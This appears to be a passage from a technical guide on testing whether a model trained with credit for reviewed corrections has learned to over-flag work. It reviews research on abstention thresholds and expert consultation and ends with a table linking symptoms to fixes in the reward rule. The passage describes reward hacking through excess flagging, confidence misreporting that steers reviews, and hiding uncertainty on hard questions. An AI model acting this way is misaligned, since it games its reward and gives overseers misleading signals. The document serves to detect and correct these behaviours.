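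The probabilities the model assigns to possible answers provide another signal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence and a calibrated measure based on those probabilities each added separate information for predicting when four models would abstain. The correlation between the two was only 0.3 to 0.4, so disagreement between them is normal, and the firm should worry only if training increases it.

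If the firm can't run forced-solo tests, it can use Gaebler and Goel's method to compare the model before and after training. Suppose the original model submits 60% of its drafts without a flag, and 80% of those are right. The trained model submits 75% without a flag, and 70% of those are right. The higher submission rate and lower accuracy together indicate that the model's threshold for submitting without a flag has fallen. If both figures had risen, the model might just have improved. The method assumes that training moves success rates up or down in a fairly regular way. If training also makes success rates more or less spread out, the same pattern can appear with no change in the threshold.

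The model may also have had a low threshold for answering before this training. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, and their average scores fell below zero on hard questions. Telling them to use their stated confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference.

### Changing the charge

The last test checks whether the model's flagging changes with the number of points deducted for a review. Under full credit, deductions of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 should put the break-even point at 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. If the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the share it flags should fall by ten percentage points with each increase. If a wrong answer scores five points less than a right one, as in the earlier example of a harmful mistake, raising the deduction by 0.10 lowers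 the break-even point by only 0.02.

If the training prompts stated the charge, the firm can test the model at different charges by changing the number in the prompt. Otherwise, the model has no way to detect a change in the charge, so the firm has to briefly train a separate copy at each charge.

The firm should check individual questions as well as the overall rate. If the model submits a question at a charge of 0.10, it should not flag that question at 0.30. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* applied this check to 12 versions of small open models that could answer or abstain, with no expert to help. The prompt stated a threshold, which was how likely an answer had to be right for the model to give it. On average, the models declined to answer 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. The figure reached 40% for one version.

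A developer who looks only at the overall abstention rate might mistake the effect of prompt wording for a careful response to incentives. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it.

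Training on the stated threshold helped only partly. One model trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Asking for a short reply raised its answer rate at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. A copy trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but asking for a short reply had the same effect on it. The contract firm should therefore test the model at charges it didn't use in training, and with reworded prompts that keep the charge the same.

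Test results also depend on how much the model reasons. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as escalating. With extended reasoning off, this raised the share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%. When the model was given the same information with extended reasoning on, the share was 78.8%. The model would therefore seem fairly responsive to the stated harm of errors if tested with reasoning on, but hardly responsive if tested with it off.

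Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that reasoning can also hide a change caused by training. He fine-tuned copies of a model on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. He didn't study flagging, but a firm that might switch reasoning off to save money should run all four tests with reasoning on and again with it off.

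If the flag rate barely changes as the penalty for flagging rises, the penalty isn't affecting the model's decisions, perhaps because the model learned a fixed habit or follows the wording of the prompt. If the rate falls as it should but is too high at every penalty, the model may be underestimating its own accuracy. If the rate falls mainly because the model stops flagging the hardest questions, the higher penalty is leading it to hide uncertainty where reviews are most valuable.

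### Excess consultation before any training on reviews

The most detailed study of the charge test is by You and colleagues, who gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer or consult an expert, whose stated accuracy was 60%, 80% or 95%. Consulting carried a fixed charge of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, plus a charge for waiting, set at one of six levels from 0 to 1.5. The study tested each model on every question under all 54 combinations of expert accuracy and charges.

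To work out when each model should have consulted the expert, the researchers measured its confidence with a prompt that didn't mention an expert, then adjusted that confidence to match the model's actual accuracy. By the same rule as the contract firm's, a model should consult the expert when its adjusted confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus both charges.

At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5, the models still consulted the expert between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time. Poor calibration can't explain this, because at that penalty even a right answer from the expert scores less than a wrong one from the model.

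Raising the waiting penalty from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced consultation by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four of the seven models it increased consultation by 12 to 14 points. The mention of waiting seems to be part of the cause, because telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds also increased consultation in five of them, even with no points at stake. The models also hardly responded to the expert's stated accuracy. Raising it from 60% to 95% with no penalties should have increased consultation by at least 42 points, but the largest increase was 5.6 points.

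All seven models consulted more often when they were less confident. They could identify the larger of two numbers almost every time, but when they had to use the accuracies and the charge to work out which action would score more, they chose correctly only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Giving them both expected scores raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%.

You et al. chose the seven models partly because they consulted between 5% and 95% of the time when help was free, and tested them with reasoning turned off. The rates may therefore not apply to other models or settings. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 clearly consulted on more than half the questions even when doing so guaranteed a loss.

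Fine-tuning three of the models on whether to consult an expert cut the points they lost by 59% to 87%, from at least 0.100 per question to at most 0.041, but made their choices less consistent. An expert with 95% accuracy at a charge of 0.20 is worth the same as one with 80% accuracy at a charge of 0.05, so a model should make the same choice in both cases. Across groups of three equivalent conditions like these, the models' choices differed within 5% to 10% of groups before training and 11% to 31% after. A developer who measured only the average points lost would miss the increase in inconsistency.

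In a separate task where eight models could consult a larger one, an external rule that chose between fixed answers gained 0.180 to 0.273 points per question. The rule did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of the model's confidence on each question. The gain therefore came mainly from responding correctly to the charges rather than from spotting the hard questions.

None of the seven models in this study had learned to consult from being rewarded for corrected outputs, but a developer could easily have concluded that they had. The eight models tested by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju differed just as widely before any training on escalation. With no stated cost, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was 53%, GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when its accuracy was 91%, and Llama 3.3 70B usually escalated even at the highest accuracies. A contract model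 built on GPT-5-nano or Llama 3.3 70B could fail the forced-solo test before the firm had trained it.

Excess flagging alone therefore doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit the reward. The firm should also run all four tests on the original model, with the same questions, prompts and settings, and compare the results with the trained model's. Kaplan also recommends comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to estimate how much of the apparent change is noise.

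Even a clear increase in flagging could come from another part of training, such as a length penalty. To test whether the credit for corrections caused it, the firm can train a second copy on the same questions with only that credit removed. If both copies flag more, the credit isn't the main cause.

### From symptom to reward rule

The table lists the changes to try first. Unless a row says otherwise, the symptom counts only if it is stronger in the trained model than in the original.

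| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to the reward rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves flagged questions alone more often than the threshold for that type | Review charge too low, or corrections scored too generously | Set the charge to the real review cost and have someone other than the reviewer score corrections |
| Drafts are worse when review is available | The draft earns the lawyer's score | Score the draft separately, or lower the credited share |
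| The trained model solves fewer flagged questions alone than the original did | Too little reward or practice on questions it flags | Reward drafts on flagged questions and include attempts without review |
| Unflagged drafts include types that are right too rarely | Charge too high, or errors in unflagged answers go unpunished | Lower the charge to the real cost, audit unflagged answers and include the harm from errors |
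| Stated confidence changes when it determines whether a review happens | Misreporting earns more reward | Correct the charge, or let a separate router decide |
| Flagging doesn't respond to the charge | The charge has too little effect on the flag, or the model no longer tries both options | Apply the charge to the flag tokens, stop dividing by the standard deviation and sample both options |
| The original model flags just as many questions it could solve | A habit from before this training | Keep the credit rule, and train the decision directly or use an outside rule |
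| The flag rate changes on live work but not on saved questions | A different mix of questions | None |
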